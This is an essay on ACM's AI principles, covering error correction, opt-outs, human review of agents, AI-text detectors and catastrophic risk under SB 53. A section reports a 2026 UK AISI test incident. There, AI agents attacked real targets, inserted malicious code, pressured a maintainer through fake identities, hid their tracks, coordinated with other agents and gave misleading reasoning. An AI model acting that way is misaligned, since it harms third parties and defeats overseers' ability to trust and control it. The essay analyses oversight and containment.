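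Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that a certain doctor has lost her licence, and she reports the error. The provider has several options:

- It can block answers that name her, though the chatbot may repeat the claim when a question describes her without naming her.
- It can give the model the correct fact whenever a relevant question arrives, which works only if the system recognises the question as relevant.
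- It can retrain the model slightly on the correct fact. That may fix the direct question while leaving indirect ones wrong, and it may disturb unrelated answers.
- It can add the case to the tests for its next model.

None of these is as reliable as changing a field in a database. A repository would still be useful, because regulators and customers could see which subjects produce the most errors. The 2022 statement already called for a log of errors, and the new principle would let outsiders read it. But the doctor may not want a false allegation about her on a public page, and someone with a grudge could submit a false correction. The provider would therefore have to check entries and sometimes hide them.

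Matthews defended control over personal data with an analogy. A house cleaner needs access to private rooms, but no client would accept a cleaner who photographed everything in them and used the pictures for another purpose. Under the principle, people can opt out. This works best before training, when the provider can remove a person's records from the dataset. Even then, a blog the person wrote under their own name is easier to find than a friend's description of them.

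Opting out is much harder after training. The surest way to remove the influence of someone's data is to retrain the model without it, which a provider is unlikely to do for each request. Machine unlearning methods require less computation and are meant to make the model behave as though it had never been trained on the data. However, a model that has stopped repeating a fact may still contain it, and a clever prompt may extract it. In practice, a provider may apply the request only to its next model. If it has released the current one for public download, it cannot recall the copies.

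In June 2023, the US committee helped to issue principles whose full effect depends on preventing "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact) and on getting models to "unlearn" information. Its letter to the Copyright Office that November mentioned both among the problems that researchers were trying to solve.

A person who opts out of training can still lose privacy in other ways. The *FAQ on Generative AI* from BSR, a responsible-business consultancy, warns that models may infer things about a user and that their outputs may re-identify people in anonymised data. A model can draw such inferences from what it learned about other people. A chatbot that searches the web may also find the woman's blog while answering a question, even if her provider left it out of the training data. A law based on this principle should therefore specify whether an opt-out covers the current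 model, future models and web searches, because a person who ticks the box will probably assume it covers all three.

### Human review of an agent's work

The demand for a human in the loop is hardest to meet with an AI agent, which carries out a task by taking a series of actions in software. If a hospital asked an agent to reorganise its patient records and the job took 3,000 steps, a reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each would need 16 hours and 40 minutes, which would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

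The hospital could instead review only the steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting a record or sending a message. Reviewing 60 of these at two minutes each would take two hours. But steps that look harmless separately can cause harm in combination. The agent might copy records to a temporary folder at step 400 and give an outside contractor access to that folder at step 2,100.

Approving a plan at the start would not be enough either. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published guidance on managing the risks of agents in February 2026. As PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* describes it, agents can set sub-goals, revise their plans and delegate tasks to other agents, and "unsupervised execution" is one of the distinct threats. The hospital's approval would mean little once the agent changed the plan, and the reviewer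 might never see what a second agent did.

On the strict definition, a person is in the loop only if an agent's actions need their approval before taking effect. Many companies would also count a person who watches the agent's activity and can stop it, but an agent that works faster than anyone can read may do the damage before that person reacts. Even the strict definition is met by a clerk who clicks "approve" 3,000 times and is unlikely to catch much, so Matthews's distinction between errors that people can and cannot check is a better test than whether someone is "in the loop".

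For a high-risk agent, the most practical approach is probably to require approval before irreversible actions, limit the agent's access so that its other actions can do little damage, and keep a complete audit trail. This doesn't meet the literal terms of the clause, but it would protect patients better than a nominal review of every action.

### Detecting AI-generated content

The transparency principle depends on people disclosing that they used AI. Schools and employers often want to identify undisclosed use, and software companies sell detectors that they claim can do this. In a statement dated 6 October 2023, ACM's US committee advised against relying on these tools. Simson Garfinkel, the statement's lead author, said that nobody could reliably detect AI-generated text and images at the time, and that a good detector would help developers build a generator that evades it. ACM's *Can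 We Ensure That Systems for Detecting Generative AI Are Accurate* (2023) summarises the six principles.

Two of the principles restrict automatic rejection of work. For images and other media, automatic rejection is acceptable only if the risk of rejecting genuine work is extremely low and a person handles appeals. For text in high-stakes settings, such as coursework or applications for credit or jobs, it is generally unacceptable even if the decision can be appealed. The other principles call for codes of conduct on the use of AI, a right to contest adverse decisions, training for human evaluators and more research funding.

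AI-text detectors have improved since 2023, especially on long, unedited passages, although rewriting can still defeat them. How much the improvement helps depends on how common AI-written work is. Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 200, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 180 AI-written essays and 98 genuine ones, so about 35% of the flagged students would be innocent. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag only about ten students, or 5% of those flagged, but a university that rejected flagged essays automatically would still punish those ten.

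European law now also tries to make detection easier. According to Forkast, rules that took effect in August 2026 require watermarks in synthetic content. A watermark can be better evidence than a guess based on style, but a missing one does not prove that a person wrote the text, because some generators add no mark and editing can remove one. The committee's advice on high-stakes text therefore remains sound. A university can use a detector to decide which essays to look at more closely, but should not fail a student on its result alone.

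## Whether the texts address catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or comparable damage, including from loss of human control over AI. A refused loan or a wrongly flagged essay, by contrast, harms one person, and someone can usually correct the mistake. ACM's committees used the word "catastrophic" in 2023, but that does not show that their principles address such risks. Comparing the principles with a law written to address catastrophic risk is a better test.

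### A yardstick from California

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

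- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what they do if it does, and how they protect it from theft. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send a state agency summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Every developer of a covered model, whatever its revenue, must report a critical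 safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

Fifty deaths is a much lower threshold than human extinction, but the law still leaves out many serious harms. If a faulty program set the wrong drug doses across a chain of hospitals and killed 60 patients in one night, the deaths would not count, because no advanced model did any of the things on the list. A credit model that wrongly refused a million people would not count either. A text can therefore fail this test and still protect people from grave harm.

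### The three statements against the yardstick

The 2017 statement is about bias and error. None of its seven principles concerns weapons, attacks or loss of control, so it has almost nothing in common with SB 53.

The 2022 statement comes closer, because it places "systems with risk to human life" among those that need the most transparency, alongside systems used in hiring, housing and credit. The hospital program would belong there, so on this point the statement covers more than the Californian law. But Baeza-Yates and Matthews have in mind a single system in a known setting, with an operator who can withdraw it. They rank systems by the impact of their use, whereas SB 53 has developers assess what a model can do. A ranking by use could put a general-purpose model near the bottom if its customers mostly use it to write emails, even if it could also help someone make a pathogen.

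Only the 2023 statement uses the word "catastrophic". Its introduction, which ACM SIGAI reproduces, refers to generative AI's "potential to cause significant or even catastrophic harm" and calls for great care in research and development as well as in use. The committees do not define the phrase. Their list of concerns includes accuracy, disinformation, privacy, bias, security and the replacement of human jobs, but not weapons or loss of control.

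None of the eight principles names a route to catastrophe or a level of capability that would trigger extra precautions. The security principle mentions malware, but mainly as a danger to people who run generated code. The high-risk clause comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. In one respect its ban is stricter than SB 53, which requires developers to assess and disclose catastrophic risks but does not itself forbid them from releasing a dangerous model. However, a regulator applying ACM's ban to catastrophic risks would have to work out which systems posed them without guidance from the text.

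Matthews's focus on the "highest severity, highest probability of consequence", as she put it to BigDATAwire, might not lead regulators to such systems either. Catastrophic risks are severe, but their probability may be low and is usually disputed. If one system kills 100 people every year and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 100,000, the expected number of deaths is the same. A regulator who multiplied severity by probability would treat the two alike, but one who required both to be high would leave the second unregulated.

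### A narrow and a broad reading

These gaps support a narrow reading of ACM's texts, in which the texts concern near-term harms and the 2023 phrase has no consequences. This reading assumes that a statement's demands determine its scope, regardless of its introduction, and that catastrophic risks require separate measures, such as tests for dangerous capabilities.

On a broad reading, the principles apply to harm of any size. They call for impact assessments, audit trails, limits on deployment and plans for suspending a system, and set no upper limit on the harm these measures should prevent. This reading assumes that large failures have much the same causes as small ones: careless testing, unclear responsibility and no plan for stopping. That assumption makes some sense, since air accident investigators use the same flight recorders to study near misses and crashes.

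The broad reading is weakest on timing. Most of ACM's firmest demands concern records and responsibility after harm has occurred. An audit trail helps people find out what went wrong, and redress helps those who suffered from it. The lender can reopen 400 applications after discovering an import error, but nobody can undo the deaths from a pandemic. If harm is irreversible, only measures that work beforehand are of much use. A plan for suspension also assumes that the operator will notice the problem in time and still be able to stop the system.

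### The July 2026 test

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, can be used to check the broad reading. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full abilities, it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

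In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. In another run, an agent left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

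The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but its security team didn't notice unusual traffic until 28 July, when it shut down every run within an hour.

Several of ACM's principles fit this case well:

- **Impact assessment.** Routine assessments might have caught a mistake that AISI acknowledged: it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.
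- **Responsibility for the whole system.** AISI did not build Mythos 5, but the 2022 statement would still hold it responsible, because it chose the internet access, removed the filters and, in some runs, misconfigured the task so that the agent believed it had no legitimate solution.
- **Audit trails.** AISI could count the unauthorised actions only because it had transcripts of the runs.
- **Suspension.** AISI stopped the tests promptly once it knew of the problem, whereas ACM's principle asks only for a written plan.

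Other principles fit less well. The 2023 high-risk clause requires a human in the loop, and a person who had to approve every outgoing message and code submission could have blocked the attack. But the clause governs whether a system may "operate", and it is unclear whether a laboratory test counts as operating. The agent used fake identities to simulate humans, but the duty to disclose this falls on whoever offers a product. AISI was not offering one and did not know that the agent was posing as several people.

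The principle on explanation raises a harder problem. On 23 October AISI (2026) published a second report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why the model had failed to stay within its limits. The accompanying paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), describes replaying the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An auditor who trusted the model's written reasoning might have concluded that it had made an innocent mistake. ACM's committees had identified this danger in 2022 but offered no way to tell a true explanation from a false one.

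None of ACM's principles calls for containing a system that may exceed its instructions, and its security principles do not cover the possibility that the system itself might become the attacker. AISI's lessons are mostly about containment: tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and tests that assume a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

The incident is imperfect evidence about catastrophic risk. AISI stressed that the agents worked under conditions unavailable to ordinary users, and that it could not be sure when they understood that their actions were real. The damage was far below SB 53's thresholds. The law would probably not have required anyone to report the incident, since nobody was hurt and the provision on deceptive models covers only deception of the developer. Still, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one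 of the routes to catastrophe that the law names, and AISI wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented success. The broad reading holds for investigating such an incident and assigning responsibility for it, but not for preventing one, unless an impact assessment happens to identify the danger.

### The TechBriefs

Some of the missing measures appear in ACM's TechBriefs. When ACM (2023) announced its January 2023 brief on safer algorithmic systems, it acknowledged that algorithms in complex systems could threaten "opportunity, liberty, and even life itself" and that no such system could be perfectly safe. The brief recommended a culture of safety, independent oversight, and research on better testing, audit trails and monitoring. AISI lacked monitoring, but a call for research on it is much weaker than a call for testers to use it.

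The TPC's TechBrief on generative AI followed in the summer of 2023 and considered larger-scale risks. According to insideBIGDATA's *What Does the Commercialization of Generative AI Mean for Society?* (2023), the brief described large-scale risks to individuals, society and the planet that required a rapid, internationally coordinated response. ACM SIGAI adds that the brief favoured regulation at every stage from design to deployment, across the whole supply chain, with controls proportionate to the scale of the risk. Such rules could apply to a developer before it released a model, which most of ACM's principles do not. But "large-scale" is as vague as "catastrophic". Disinformation and carbon emissions are also large-scale risks, and a government could follow the brief's advice without ever testing whether a model could help with weapons.

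In June 2026, a month before the incident, ACM issued a TechBrief on agentic AI, the type of system involved in AISI's test.

### Extinction risk and existing harms

A month before ACM's committees issued their 2023 principles, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement. It is 22 words long, according to Michigan Public's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023), and calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Digital Journal's *Doomsday tech* (2026) reports that hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures signed it, including the heads of leading American laboratories.

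According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the text was kept short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It was meant to open up discussion and show how many experts shared that concern. Signatories did not have to agree about probabilities or remedies. The statement is clear about the outcome they fear but proposes no measures, so a government that accepted it would not know what to do next. ACM's committees proposed many measures but said almost nothing about the worst outcomes.

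There is a serious argument for ACM's emphasis on present harms. Existing systems refuse people loans, misidentify them to the police and leak their data. Investigators can document these harms, and lawmakers can see whether a remedy works. No one can test a forecast of extinction in the same way. Another concern is proportion. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes how, in the pessimistic scenario, the possibility of extinction "dwarfs the significance of all other problems". Anyone who accepts that premise can justify giving nearly all the available money and attention to a single danger, however improbable, and always putting victims of present harms second.

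The usual reply, which AlgorithmWatch attributes to proponents of the scenario, is that some dangers have to be prevented because a superintelligent system would act too quickly and cleverly for anyone to stop it. Waiting for documented cases would be a mistake if they are right. If they are wrong, the burden of acting early depends on what governments do. Requiring developers to report incidents and secure their models would be a fairly small burden and would also help with ordinary failures. Halting the development of the largest models would be a much greater burden.

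The argument about evidence has also become weaker since 2023. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and that Meta reported a similar case in August. These incidents are far from an extinction event, and people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. But investigators can now study the loss of control over an AI system, which they hardly could when ACM's committees wrote their principles. Those who put existing harms first can now count some forms of loss of control as existing harms.

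The debate over human extinction had revived by September. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. ACM does not appear to have made a statement on the revived debate.

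### Silence or open disagreement

ACM would struggle to agree on a position on catastrophic risk. Three researchers shared the 2018 Turing Award, ACM's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the statement on extinction risk from AI. The third, Yann LeCun, has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. There is no reason to think ACM's members are more united.

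Staying silent on extinction risk has some advantages for ACM. Estimates of that risk depend on biology, military strategy and guesses about how governments would behave, as well as on computing. Taking either side could also make ACM look like a participant in a dispute between companies, several of which employ its members.

Policymakers may not read ACM's silence on extinction as neutral. An official who finds detailed advice on bias, copyright and emissions in ACM's statements, but nothing on extinction, could reasonably infer that computing experts do not take the risk seriously. Another official could point to the phrase "catastrophic harm" and infer the opposite. Neither official would learn from the statements that experts are divided, or why.

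An open account of the disagreement would be more useful, provided that it explained the reasons for each view and not just how many members held it. Suppose one member puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. They may differ over how quickly AI will improve, whether a capable system would pursue goals its developers did not intend, or whether people could still shut it down. A policymaker who knew the reasons could watch for evidence on those points. The two members might also agree on more than their estimates suggest. Both could support incident reporting and limits on what agents can reach during tests, because AISI's experience justifies these measures even if extinction is very unlikely. They would probably disagree about a halt to the largest models.

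The main danger is that opponents of regulation would quote "experts disagree" as a reason to do nothing, as the tobacco industry did with doubts about smoking. ACM could reduce that danger by listing the measures its experts support despite their disagreement, alongside those they dispute. A TechBrief would suit this purpose and could record dissenting views without requiring the whole membership to agree on a number.
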